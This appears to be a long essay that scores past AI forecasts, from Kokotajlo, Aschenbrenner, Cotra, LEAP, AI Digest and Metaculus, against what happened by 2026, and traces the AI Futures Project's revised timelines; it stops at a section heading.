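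At the start of the 2026 chapter, AI assistants finally become useful for serious work. Hundreds of millions of people talk to chatbots regularly, but economic growth hasn't accelerated. Kokotajlo thinks his forecast for users was too low and puts the actual number in the billions. He also predicted that chatbots would learn to talk about their own feelings because users would find flat denials boring. He calls this partly right, since companies have moved away from the early scripted denials in different directions.

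Kokotajlo was most clearly wrong about propaganda. In his story, AI-driven persuasion and censorship have split the internet into four territories by 2026, one each for the Western left, the Western right, the Chinese government and the Russian government. A Christian coalition has its own email, payment and news services. In reality, Elon Musk bought Twitter and Trump created Truth Social, but AI didn't cause either, and many left-leaning users stayed on Twitter. Kokotajlo accepts that he was probably wrong. He adds that only the platforms and the people who run bot farms have the data to measure the effect of AI-driven propaganda.

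Spicer noticed that the technical predictions were more accurate than those about society, and that the essay was if anything too cautious about what AI could do. In the 2024 chapter, for example, models that write notes to themselves as they work quickly get distracted and produce gibberish, but OpenAI's o1, released that year, made this kind of step-by-step reasoning work well.

Collier suggested that people who expect rapid progress in AI tend to underestimate how long things take in the physical world. Kokotajlo called this a myth and replied that AI had spread through society faster than he predicted. His reply doesn't answer Collier's point, because people can adopt a chatbot without anyone building a factory. But the essay's error about chip factories is weak evidence for a general rule, because they were the only large physical project in the essay.

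### Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness*

Aschenbrenner's central argument is a calculation he calls counting OOMs, or orders of magnitude. As Dubach (2026) explains in *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, he expected training computation to grow by half an order of magnitude a year, a factor of about 3.2, and algorithms to become more efficient at the same rate. Together, these trends would make effective compute grow tenfold each year. He added a less certain gain from "unhobbling", or letting a model use abilities it already has, for instance by giving it tools or letting it reason step by step. He concluded that if these trends continued from GPT-4, it was "strikingly plausible" that AI could do an AI researcher's work by 2027.

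Aschenbrenner's two main growth rates were nearly exact. Scott Alexander's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (Astral Codex Ten, 2026) cites Epoch AI's estimates that training computation grew 3.6-fold a year and algorithmic efficiency 3.0-fold, or 10.7-fold combined. An audit in June 2025 found more variation between individual models. xAI's Grok 3 had used more than twice the projected computation, while recent OpenAI and Anthropic models had used roughly a third to two thirds of it. Outsiders can only estimate these figures. Aschenbrenner deserves moderate credit, because he was extending trends that others had already measured.

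In *IIIa. Racing to the Trillion-Dollar Cluster*, a chapter on the industrial build-out, he predicted that companies would spend many trillions of dollars on chips, data centres and power before the end of the decade. His more immediate forecasts are easier to check:

| Forecast for 2026 | Latest figure | Result |
|---|---|---|
| About $500 billion of AI investment worldwide | About $725 billion of planned capital spending at four companies | Ahead |
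| A training cluster that draws 1 gigawatt | A data centre of about 0.95 gigawatts in September | Roughly on time |
| $100 billion in annualised AI revenue by mid-year | Over $65 billion at Anthropic in July | Late |

The investment figure comes from Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion in 2026* (2026). Some of this money isn't for AI, but the figure also leaves out other investors. The data centre is xAI's Colossus 2, and its size comes from Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026*. In mid-2025 the largest known training clusters had only a third to a half of the chips that Aschenbrenner projected, but the build-out has since caught up. However, a data centre's capacity is only an upper limit on what one training run can use.

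The verdict on a forecast can depend heavily on when it is graded, as happened with Aschenbrenner's forecast of AI revenue. In March 2026, a reviewer called it his clearest miss, because even the most generous figure was $60 billion and the usual estimates for OpenAI and Anthropic were under $30 billion each. By the end of July, Anthropic's reported revenue had more than tripled from those estimates. If it keeps doubling every six months, as Aschenbrenner expected of the leading company, it will reach $100 billion in November, about five months later than he forecast.

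His political forecasts have a weaker record. He argued that AI companies' algorithmic secrets and model weights would give the United States a lasting advantage if the companies protected them, and that open models would fall behind. On the essay's second anniversary in June 2026, a public scorecard marked this as the essay's one clear error. It put the Chinese models DeepSeek V4 and Qwen 3.7 Max three to six months behind the best American ones, at a fraction of the price. Better protection of the weights also wouldn't prevent distillation, in which developers imitate a leading model by training on its answers. In Aschenbrenner's defence, the best models are still proprietary, and one reader of the scorecard argued that a lag of months doesn't make a race with China any less urgent.

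There is little sign that China has joined the race. Participants in another discussion of the essay noted that Chinese spending on AI was small by American standards, and that the Chinese government had discouraged imports of Nvidia's H200 chips. The AI Futures Project made a similar error in the *AI 2027* chapter "China Wakes Up". Aschenbrenner's warning that China would steal American models is harder to judge, because a successful theft might never become public.

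He also predicted that the American government would start its own AGI project by 2027 or 2028. It hasn't yet done so. In September 2026 Trump and several AI companies agreed on a voluntary accord to "self-police" development, as the Associated Press described it. The accord involves the government to some extent but leaves the companies in charge.

The scorecard covers eight predictions and marks three as on track, one as wrong, two as open and two as too early to grade. One prediction marked as on track is that models would outperform college graduates in knowledge work by 2025 or 2026. The evidence given is a score of about 83% on GDPval, a test of professional tasks, which supports a narrower claim. The scorecard's author runs a website devoted to it and used Anthropic's Claude for much of the research and drafting. The author also specified in advance what would change each verdict.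 For example, the verdict on open models would return to "open" if they fell more than about 18 months behind for two generations in a row.

### Cotra's biological anchors

Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors* describes Cotra's method. She used the computation that a human brain performs to estimate how much computation it would take to train a neural network of similar power with 2020 methods. That figure was very uncertain, so she used several "anchors" and gave each a weight. Some assumed that the AI had to learn tasks lasting seconds, and others tasks lasting years. The most extreme anchor counted the computation in all animal brains throughout evolution. She then projected how fast better algorithms would reduce the computation required, and how fast cheaper chips and larger budgets would increase the amount developers could buy. Training becomes affordable on the date when developers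 can buy as much computation as it requires.

In 2023, Tom Davidson accounted for AI helping with AI research, which moved Cotra's median forecast from around 2050 (2053 in the figures Alexander uses) to 2043. Two years later, John Crox compared the forecast's inputs with what had happened since 2020. According to Astral Codex Ten, Cotra had expected effective compute to grow 3.6-fold a year, while Epoch AI's figure was 10.7-fold. Over five years, those rates give increases of 600-fold and 140,000-fold.

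Suppose, as a simplification, that transformative AI needs a trillion times the effective compute of the largest model in 2020. If effective compute grows 3.6-fold a year, reaching that level takes log(10¹²)/log(3.6), or about 22 years. At 10.7-fold a year, it takes under 12. Cotra's full model has more parts, but faster growth brings its date forward too. Crox got 2030 by using Epoch AI's numbers in Davidson's version.

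Most of the error came from Cotra's forecast of algorithmic progress. She expected algorithms to become about 30% more efficient each year, while the later estimate was 200%. Her main source was a 2020 paper by Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown on image recognition. They found that matching the performance of AlexNet, a 2012 program, took 44 times less computation by 2019, which is a halving every 16 months, or an efficiency gain of 68% a year. Cotra then lowered the rate because researchers can optimise directly for a narrow benchmark but not for transformative AI. This adjustment was in the wrong direction, since later research found that measured progress can differ tenfold between tasks and is slower on easy ones like matching AlexNet, where researchers have already found most of the improvements. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* surveys newer estimates, which put efficiency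 gains in the main stage of training at several-fold a year.

Astral Codex Ten's *Mis-estimating one parameter can ruin the whole project* defends Cotra by arguing that no other study of algorithmic progress existed. This is slightly too generous, since she also cited a 2013 paper on six other domains, though that paper pointed to similar or slower rates. Even the unadjusted 68% would have been far too low. The fairer criticism is that she admitted spending the least time on this part of the model, even though the forecast date depended heavily on it.

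Critics at the time mostly objected to other things. Many found the anchors arbitrary, but Alexander reports that keeping only the most plausible anchor barely changes the estimates. Eliezer Yudkowsky expected a new approach to AI to make the whole calculation irrelevant, and so far none has. In *Biological anchors external review*, Lin gave reasons to doubt that the architectures of 2022 would scale to AGI at all. If they don't, Cotra's dates are too early. Later progress is evidence against that doubt but can't rule it out until someone builds AGI.

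Two critics came closer. The blogger Nostalgebraist argued that a model that looks complicated could depend on just one or two parameters, and mentioned algorithmic progress in passing. Marius Hobbhahn thought the model was overconfident because it used single values for important inputs instead of ranges. The model gave less than a 10% chance to dates as early as those Alexander now regards as typical.

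Alexander considers a date in the 2050s no longer plausible. But he co-wrote *AI 2027*, and the Forecasting Research Institute's panel still had a median of 2050 in June 2026, using its own definition of AGI. Events have refuted one of Cotra's inputs but have not yet shown that her median is wrong, and Crox's date of 2030 is itself a forecast.

Her error also reappears in *What 2026 Looks Like*. Kokotajlo took her projections for chip prices and algorithms and made them about 50% faster, which implied a tenfold gain in algorithmic efficiency between 2020 and 2025. At Epoch AI's rate of 3.0-fold a year, the gain was about 240-fold. Spicer's review stops at 2024, so his count doesn't include this error. Because Kokotajlo used her projections, the two works are not independent tests of forecasting. His predictions about products succeeded despite a large error in one of the numbers behind them.

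### Comparison with other forecasters

Arb, a research firm, has scored the predictions of older futurists, and Spicer used its scale, on which a prediction gets 2 points if it is right, 1 if it is a near miss or ambiguous and 0 if it is wrong. Isaac Asimov, the science fiction writer, averaged 0.82. The State of AI Report has recorded 33 hits, 13 partials and 23 misses since 2018. These figures fit on one scale if partials count as half:

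| Forecaster | Predictions | Fully right | With half credit | How far ahead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo, 2022–2024 | 35 | 54% | 67% | Up to about three years |
| State of AI Report | 69 | 48% | 57% | One year |
| Asimov | – | – | 41% | 36 years on average |

Spicer published an average of 1.43 points for Kokotajlo, which would be 72%, but his yearly counts give 1.34, or 67%.

Kokotajlo's lead over the State of AI Report could easily be due to chance. Even if every prediction were independent, the 95% range for the share of fully correct predictions would be 38% to 71% for Kokotajlo and 36% to 60% for the report. The predictions also differ in difficulty. The State of AI Report deliberately predicts unlikely events, such as the collapse of a particular acquisition, while Spicer's list of Kokotajlo's predictions includes "The hype is building".

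Arb tries to correct for this by multiplying each correctness score by a difficulty from 1 (already widely known) to 5 (no trend to go on), for a maximum of 10. Kokotajlo averaged 3.37 predicting three years ahead, and Asimov averaged 2.50 predicting 36 years ahead. That gap is much smaller than the difference in time spans would suggest, so Asimov may well have been the better forecaster.

With half credit for partly correct predictions, the State of AI Report scored 75% on what companies would do and 63% on research, but 38% on both geopolitics and investment. The last two scores cover only four predictions each, but Kokotajlo and Aschenbrenner were also better at forecasting technology than politics. This matters for *AI 2027* because its endings depend on a committee vote and a treaty.

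Many of the report's failed predictions came true later. In 2018 it predicted that access to Taiwanese and South Korean chipmakers would become an explicit part of the trade war between the United States and China. It graded this a miss in 2019, but by 2022 chips were at the centre of American export controls. Not every failed AI forecast was premature, though. Cotra expected algorithms to improve more slowly than they did, and Kokotajlo expected the same export controls two years later than they came.

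### What such a small record can show

People still talk about *What 2026 Looks Like* largely because it did well. If 50 people had written scenarios in 2021 and each had a 5% chance of looking this impressive by luck, the chance of at least one such success would be 1 − 0.95⁵⁰, or about 92%. Probably far fewer people wrote one, since Kokotajlo wrote his partly because so few people attempted detailed scenarios. But other kinds of forecasts can fail too. Kokotajlo told Collier that several people he knew at OpenAI and Anthropic had expected AGI by now. He considers them a small minority compared with everyone who dismissed AGI as science fiction, but nobody has a complete list of either group.

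The reviewers are also close to the people they review. Spicer changed several scores after showing them to Kokotajlo's colleague Eli Lifland, who didn't check or endorse them all. Collier went through the essay with Kokotajlo himself. On the launch day of *AI 2027*, Astral Codex Ten introduced Kokotajlo's earlier essay by saying "He got it all right", before listing exceptions. Spicer, a sympathetic reader, put the count at 19 out of 35. Aschenbrenner is harder to separate from his forecasts because he has turned his essay into the investment thesis of a hedge fund, as Fortune (2026) reports.

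Accuracy over a few years can still be strong evidence against some views. Someone who believed in 2021 that larger language models would soon stop improving has done much worse than Kokotajlo. But his essay's accuracy, like that of the 2025 part of *AI 2027*, is far weaker evidence on whether to expect superintelligence soon or steady progress. Suppose a reader gives superintelligence by 2030 a 20% chance, and thinks an essay as accurate as Kokotajlo's had a 60% chance of appearing if superintelligence will arrive by then and a 50% chance if it won't. The essay's accuracy should then raise the reader's estimate from 20% to only 23% (0.12/(0.12 + 0.40)).

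When asked how much his record should change a reader's mind, Kokotajlo answered "not zero, but not infinite either". He pointed out that *AI 2027* covers fewer years than his earlier essay but more technological changes, including large groups of cooperating agents, AIs that keep learning as they work, and the intelligence explosion.

Kokotajlo never published the part of the earlier essay that would have tested such claims. When he wrote the essay, his median for AGI was about 2029, and in his unfinished draft for 2027, AI takes over the world. He later stated this publicly because he suspected that many readers who expected AGI decades later had found the published years plausible without noticing what they were leading to. Aschenbrenner predicted that AI could do a researcher's work by the end of 2027, so his will be the first of these larger claims to reach its deadline.

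## Comparing scenario writers with forecasting panels

On a forecasting panel, many people answer the same precisely worded questions with dates or probabilities. Graders can score these answers more directly than a story. Panels have mostly underestimated how fast AI's test scores and revenue would grow, while *AI 2027* has somewhat overestimated the overall pace of progress. On the few questions that both a scenario and a panel answered, neither has been clearly more accurate.

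### How panels work

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which brought together 89 specialists and 80 superforecasters, who are people with an exceptional record in earlier forecasting contests. The Hindustan Times article *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* cites a 2015 study by Barbara Mellers and colleagues, who found that superforecasters could predict events 300 days away as reliably as ordinary forecasters could predict events 60 days away. However, forecasts of AGI often look decades ahead.

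The institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which has run since mid-2025, surveys experts, superforecasters and the public every month (*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, 2025). LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) had answers from 277 experts, 58 superforecasters and 1,022 members of the public. Only 43% of the experts were computer scientists or people in industry, and the rest were economists or staff at policy think tanks. Metaculus, by contrast, lets anyone take part. AI Digest, which publishes explanations of AI progress, recruited most of the 421 respondents to its 2025 survey through X and its own newsletter.

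Some questions are easy to settle. *FutureEval Spring Results* gives the example of the average American petrol price in April 2026, which Metaculus took from government figures. AI questions are harder to settle. LEAP's experts gave a 50% chance that the United States, Britain or the European Union would restrict an AI system's initial release on safety grounds by 2030. In June 2026 the American government suspended foreign nationals' access to two Anthropic models. The suspension didn't count, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, because Anthropic had already released the models.

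AGI has no agreed test, so LEAP asks when more than half the panel will agree that it exists. Panelists are therefore forecasting a vote, which could come some time after the capability. In an earlier question about slow, moderate and rapid progress, the average expert expected 23% of the panel to say in 2030 that progress had been rapid. The institute first reported this as a 23% probability of rapid progress. But someone who gave rapid progress no chance would still answer 25% if they expected a quarter of the panel to call it rapid. The institute changed the wording after critics objected, including in *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*.

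Organisers usually combine a panel's forecasts by taking the median, which a few extreme forecasts can't move much. Metaculus gives recent forecasts more weight. In the 2022 tournament, the median forecast was about one standard deviation more accurate than individual forecasts because people's separate errors partly cancelled out, but a median can't remove an error that most of the panel shares.

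Incentives are strongest for questions that resolve soon. The tournament's organisers put people in teams and offered prizes for accuracy, hoping that the specialists and superforecasters would come to agree, but according to Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament*, they mostly didn't. In the summer 2026 Metaculus Cup, human participants shared $5,000 in proportion to their points. But nobody can reward a forecast about 2050 until long after it is made. Even short-range forecasts may get little thought. Benjamin Todd, who sits on LEAP's panel, describes his forecasts there as rushed.

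### How accurate panels have been

By late 2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had resolved. On four measures of AI progress, both groups gave low probabilities to what happened:

| What AI achieved | Superforecasters' probability | Domain experts' probability |
|---|---|---|
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad, July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Actual score on MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
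| Actual score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Actual score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Better language models raised all the scores together, so the four misses are closer to one large mistake about the speed of AI than to four separate ones. If the four outcomes had been independent, the superforecasters' figures would have implied a chance of about one in 32,000 that all four would happen, and the experts' figures about one in 500.

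Across all 38 questions, which also covered climate technology and weapons, the two groups were about equally accurate. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports that individual forecasters couldn't beat two simple rules, one that predicted no change and one that extended the current trend. The median forecast may have beaten the no-change rule, but there was no evidence that it beat the trend rule.

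LEAP's forecasters had seen three more years of progress and still underestimated its pace. In late 2025, the median expert expected the best score on LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard), a test of difficult programming problems, to be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development* acknowledges that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% just after the survey closed. A reader pointed out that the set had only 15 problems, so GPT-5.2 had solved five. With so few problems, a model whose true success rate was 14% could plausibly have got that score by luck. Todd gives the best score by the end of 2025 as 53%, which is much less likely to be due to luck.

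In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, the median expert predicted that the longest 80% time horizon would rise from 1.5 hours in April 2026 to 3.4 hours by the end of the year. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR published a figure of 3 hours 6 minutes for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview. The experts expected an 8-hour horizon in 2030, and the superforecasters expected it in 2028. Going from 3.1 to 8 hours takes 1.4 doublings, or less than six months at one doubling every four months.

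Todd (2026), in *AI wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compares more of LEAP's forecasts with what happened. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have combined annualised revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026, but it had reached about $100 billion by July. Todd forecast a top score of 32% by the end of 2026 on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, which was higher than most of the panel's forecasts. The top score was already 40% at the end of 2025 and had reached 94% by September 2026. The panel did better on the wider economy. Most forecasters expected no large effect on output or employment by now, and there hasn't been one.

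LEAP's largest miss may be in mathematics. A quarter of its experts gave a 30% chance or less that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem by 2040. Todd gave a 7% chance of this happening by the end of 2027. In September 2026, OpenAI announced a solution to one of the problems, although Todd notes that formal validation could take years. Zvi reports in *AI #196* that Levent Alpoge and Anthropic's Claude have since proved another, the Riemann Hypothesis, in a form that a computer can check.

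The AI Digest survey was more accurate on test scores. Its respondents answered around the start of 2025.

| Measure at the end of 2025 | Starting value | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (AI research engineering) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software bugs) | 72% | 88% | 81% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (basic computer tasks) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
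| FrontierMath | 24% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who name technology as the country's main problem | About 0.4% | 2% | About 0.6% |

Epoch AI also checked how often respondents' 80% intervals contained the result. For the five tests, between 70% and 87% of the intervals did, close to the expected 80%, but for revenue only 58% did. Only about a third of respondents gave intervals, and they may have been more careful than the rest.

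Respondents did less well on three questions about OpenAI's own risk ratings. The median respondent gave a 60% chance that the cybersecurity rating would rise, 65% for autonomy and 30% for biological and similar weapons. All three rose, so the Brier score for these medians is 0.26, slightly worse than answering 50% every time. Many respondents doubted that AI could devise new weapons. They also didn't expect it to give non-experts meaningful help in creating such threats, and that help was enough for the higher rating.

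AI Digest has also opened a survey for 2026, but graders can't score the full results until the year ends. There is little evidence of how accurately Metaculus forecasts AI, because its best-known AGI questions haven't resolved. Its contests test general forecasting skill, and in September 2026 an AI won the Metaculus Cup for the first time. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* cautions that nobody yet knows how far the success of AI forecasters carries over to less conventional questions. The same doubt applies to people who have proved their skill on events a few months away.

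### Scenarios and panels on the same questions

| Question | Scenario | Panel | Result | Closer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified, 2025 | *AI 2027*: 85% by mid-year | AI Digest: 88% by the end of the year | 74.5% in August, 81% in December | Panel |
| OSWorld, 2025 | *AI 2027*: 65% in August | AI Digest: 60% by the end of the year | 62–70% around the start of October, 72.6% by the end of the year | Scenario |
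| RE-Bench, end of 2025 | CFG's *Take-off*: 1.21 | AI Digest: 1.1; Metaculus: 1.21 | 1.13 | AI Digest, narrowly |
| Revenue, end of 2025 | *AI 2027*: $18 billion at the leading company | AI Digest: $16 billion at three companies | About $20 billion and $30.4 billion | Scenario |
| Revenue, end of 2026 | *AI 2027*: $55 billion at the leading company | LEAP superforecasters: $90 billion at two companies | Over $65 billion and about $100 billion by July | Neither |
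| 80% time horizon, end of 2026 | *AI 2027*: about 120 hours | LEAP experts: 3.4 hours | 3.1 hours in spring | Probably panel |

The scenario outperformed AI Digest's respondents most clearly on 2025 revenue. It had an advantage because it came out in April with recent figures, whereas AI Digest had given its respondents an OpenAI figure from August 2024. But the old figure explains only part of the respondents' error. Epoch AI estimates that the three companies' true starting total was about $6.4 billion, and threefold growth from there, the upper end of what many respondents expected, would have produced a forecast of only $19.2 billion.

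The two revenue forecasts for 2026 were closer than they look. The superforecasters predicted $90 billion for two companies combined, which implies at least $45 billion for the larger one, while the scenario predicted $55 billion for a single company. Both forecasts were too low, although the superforecasters made theirs later, with more information.

The time horizon gives the opposite result. Todd predicted 6 hours by the end of 2026 and thinks this is on track, while a doubling every four months from the spring figure would give about 14 hours. If the actual figure falls between those values, LEAP's experts will have been too low by a factor of two to four and *AI 2027* too high by a factor of nine to 20. The experts made their forecasts a year later than *AI 2027*, so their smaller error doesn't show that their method was better.

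Todd considers *AI 2027* one of the most accurate forecasts of the period, because progress has run at 70–90% of the pace it predicted. That verdict is reasonable for overall speed, but it relies on the scenario authors' own grading, and the panels answered different questions. AI Digest's respondents also do not represent sceptics well. Half of them expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030, and the AI Futures Project helped write Epoch AI's analysis of their answers.

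Other comparisons aren't possible. *AI 2027* appeared too late to be compared with the 2022 tournament on questions that resolved within a few months. Kokotajlo's 2021 scenario is closer in time, but it mostly described products, politics and spending without giving probabilities. There are no results yet for the theft of a model, the committee vote or superintelligence.

### Why good forecasters fell behind

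Forecasters do well on most questions by expecting little change. Suppose a forecaster answers 40 questions and always gives dramatic change a 5% chance. Dramatic change happens on all four AI questions and on none of the other 36. The forecaster's Brier score is 0.09, far better than the 0.25 for always answering 50%. Ten per cent of the 5% forecasts came true, which isn't terrible calibration for 40 questions. Yet the score on the AI questions alone is 0.90, close to the worst possible. A panel chosen for its members' overall records can therefore do badly on the questions where change is fast.

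An acceleration also looks like a temporary jump at first. Todd recalls that in early 2025 it was unclear whether the faster trend since 2024 would last, and that he often chose forecasts halfway between the old and new trends. Over 20 months, a time horizon that doubles every seven months grows about sevenfold, while one that doubles every four months grows 32-fold. A forecaster who gives both trends equal weight might predict 15-fold growth, which is sensible beforehand but less than half the actual growth if the fast trend continues.

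This caution was harder to justify by 2026, because the faster trend had already lasted two years. The LEAP experts' median implied a rise from 1.5 to 3.4 hours between April and December, or one doubling about every seven months, which matched METR's trend since 2019.

Todd blames part of his error on thinking about test scores in percentage points. If a score has doubled from 2% to 4%, the next two scores may be 8% and 16%, rather than 6% and 8%. He thinks his forecasts improved after he corrected this at the end of 2025.

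### Why optimists can look skilled

The answers to forecasting questions about AI depend mostly on how fast AI progresses, so a person who always chooses the highest plausible number will do well on dozens of questions when progress is fast and badly on the same questions when it is slow.

The 2022 tournament shows how this could mislead. The AI experts beat the superforecasters on AI because they expected more progress. The climate experts also expected more progress in their field than the superforecasters did, but they were further off. They forecast that hydrogen made with renewable electricity would cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024, compared with the superforecasters' $4.50. The actual price was $7.50. Experts in both fields may simply have been optimistic about their own subject, and that optimism happened to make the AI forecasts more accurate.

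In the AI Digest survey, people who expected human-level machines by 2030 forecast higher scores on AI tests. Their forecasts were about as accurate as everyone else's, though slightly worse, so expecting AGI soon wasn't enough to make someone a better forecaster, even in a year of fast AI progress. People can also agree about test scores but disagree about what they mean. Epoch AI identifies this as a major difference between Lifland and Ege Erdil, who has argued that AGI is decades away.

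*AI 2027* would also have contained more errors if progress had been slower. Short-range accuracy is weak evidence of who is right in the long run, because the Forecasting Research Institute found almost no correlation in the tournament between accuracy on short-range questions and beliefs about long-term risks.

### The panels' latest dates

| Group and milestone | Latest median | When they answered | Earlier medians |
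|---|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts survey of researchers: machines do every task better and more cheaply than people | 2042 | December 2024 | 2061 (2016), 2059 (2022), 2047 (2023) |
| AI Impacts survey of researchers: machines can automate every occupation | 2098 | December 2024 | 2164 (2022), 2116 (2023) |
| LEAP experts: AGI | 2050 | April–May 2026 | – |
| LEAP superforecasters: AGI | 2047 | April–May 2026 | – |
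| Metaculus: "weakly general" AI | August 2028 | July 2026 | – |
| Metaculus: "first general" AI | October 2032 | July 2026 | April 2033 (February 2026) |

LEAP's dates assume that AGI arrives before 2100, which the median expert considered 80% likely. On that assumption, the panel gave a 50% chance of AGI by 2050 and 75% by 2065. Without it, the median moves from 2050 to around 2057, when the conditional chance reaches about 62.5% (50% divided by 80%).

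The AI Impacts survey shows the largest shift. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) reports that the median forecast fell from 45 years away in 2016 to 18 in the latest results, which AI Impacts published in September 2026. Only 10% of the invited researchers replied, and staff at leading AI companies are probably underrepresented because those companies now publish less. Sarma and colleagues note that asking about the same milestone in different ways can shift the forecast date by 10 to 15 years.

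LEAP can show more reliably whether people have changed their minds, because it questions the same people again. A group of 264 experts and superforecasters rated AI's likely impact by 2040 in 2025 and again in 2026, using a ten-point scale on which electricity is an 8 and agriculture a 9. The experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. The superforecasters, who had been more sceptical, raised their average about twice as much.

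80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* reviewed five kinds of expert and found that every group had shortened its estimates but none was especially reliable. The dates in the table also predate METR's November assessment of Anthropic. Many individual forecasters revised their dates after that assessment, as Zvi recounts in *Quickly, There's No Time*.

One question in the 2022 tournament will test forecasts of AGI itself. It asked whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm by 2030 that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and domain experts gave it 9%.

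## Revising a forecast as evidence arrives

The AI Futures Project pushed its forecast dates back during 2025, then brought them forward in April, August and November 2026. Faster or slower AI progress explains only some of these changes. A date also moves when forecasters rebuild a model or switch to a different milestone, even if nothing new has happened in AI.

### The sequence of dates

All the dates in this table are medians, except in the last row.

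| Published | Daniel Kokotajlo | Eli Lifland | Other forecasters |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Intelligence explosion: 2028 | Superhuman Coder: 2030; TED-AI: 2031 | Nikola Jurkovic, Superhuman Coder: 2028 |
| December 2025 and January 2026 | Automated Coder: late 2029; TED-AI: December 2030 | Automated Coder: mid-2032; TED-AI: January 2035 | – |
| April 2026 | Automated Coder: mid-2028; TED-AI: about mid-2029 | Automated Coder: mid-2030; TED-AI: about mid-2033 | – |
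| August 2026 | Automated Coder: November 2027; Superhuman AI Researcher: about the end of 2028 | Automated Coder: January 2030 | Brendan Halstead, Automated Coder: January 2029 |
| 10 November 2026 | Superhuman AI Researcher: probably in 2027 | Superhuman AI Researcher: probably in 2027 | The same for all co-authors, who gave TED-AI a 35–65% chance before 2028 |

The TED-AI dates for April 2026 are approximate, because Kokotajlo and colleagues reported only that both medians had moved earlier by about a year and a half. The medians also don't show that the forecasters disagreed far more about slow outcomes than about fast ones. In the August *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Kokotajlo's 80% interval for the Automated Coder ran from January 2027 to April 2030, and Lifland's ran from June 2027 to October 2070.

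Each revision had a different mixture of causes:

| Revision | New data | New model or judgement | New definition or condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | A minor cause | A replacement model, in which AI helps less before it fully automates coding | The Automated Coder replaced the more demanding Superhuman Coder |
| April 2026 | Time horizons of newer AIs, and METR's revised test | Kokotajlo lowered the horizon he required for automated coding | None |
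| August 2026 | A minor cause | Two new methods, based on uplift and revenue | Forecasts now explicitly assumed no deliberate slowdown |
| November 2026 | METR's assessment of Anthropic | Several simple extrapolations, and a filtered version of the model | The Superhuman AI Researcher became the main milestone |

### The move later in 2025 and how the press reported it

The December 2025 revision was mostly a correction. With median inputs, the April model gave a date of 2027 or 2028 for a Superhuman Coder, while *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* gave 2032. Lifland's own median moved less, from 2030 to mid-2032, because he had already adjusted the April model's date to be later. The mid-2032 date is also for an easier milestone, so his forecast for the same milestone moved by more than two and a half years.

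Kokotajlo mostly deferred to the new model, although he intuitively expected automated coding within five years. By November 2026, he was forecasting that a Superhuman AI Researcher, a harder milestone, would arrive about two years before the date he had given for automated coding under that model's influence. The new model was better built, but it now seems to have moved his forecast in the wrong direction. This doesn't vindicate the April 2025 model, which had real errors.

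Several newspapers and the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a long-standing critic of claims about AI progress, presented the 2025 revisions as a postponement. The medians had moved later, but some coverage compared the scenario's 2027, which was a most likely year, with Lifland's new median of 2032. This made the shift look like five years, twice the actual shift in his median. Readers would also naturally have taken a postponement as evidence that AI had slowed down, but most of the change came from the forecasters revising their equations.

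The subtitle of the group's November 2026 update, *Looks Like the Intelligence Explosion Will Happen in 2027 After All*, could lead readers to the opposite mistake. It suggests a return to an earlier forecast, although Kokotajlo's published median had been 2028 and Lifland's was later still.

### The moves earlier in April and August 2026

In April, both forecasters shortened their estimates of the doubling time for time horizons in response to new data, Kokotajlo to four months and Lifland to 4.5. Gemini 3, GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6 had continued the fast growth in time horizons since 2024, and METR's revised test showed a faster trend than the previous version had. Kokotajlo also lowered, as a matter of judgement, the horizon he required for automated coding. Lifland's median moved about as far without such a change, so the shorter doubling time was probably the main cause of both revisions.

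Kokotajlo and colleagues also gave some weight to evidence from outside the tests. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, had reached annualised revenue of more than $2.5 billion nine months after its release. Researchers they respected at AI companies were still predicting automated research sooner than the group did. The group treated these predictions as weak evidence, but reasoned that if nobody at the companies had expected automated coding by 2029, that would have been a good reason to doubt it would arrive by then.

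The August revision was smaller and came more from new methods than from events. Some of the technical changes pushed the dates later. For example, the model had treated AI's contribution to the present rate of progress as zero, which made its projections slightly too fast. Kokotajlo set his date one month earlier than the model's to account for how closely events were tracking *AI 2027*. Halstead, publishing his first forecast, gave a 60% chance of an Automated Coder by January 2030 because the model's 70% felt too confident.

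Any forecaster who had been allowing for deliberate slowdowns would give an earlier date under the new condition that there would be none, even if nothing else in their forecast changed.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

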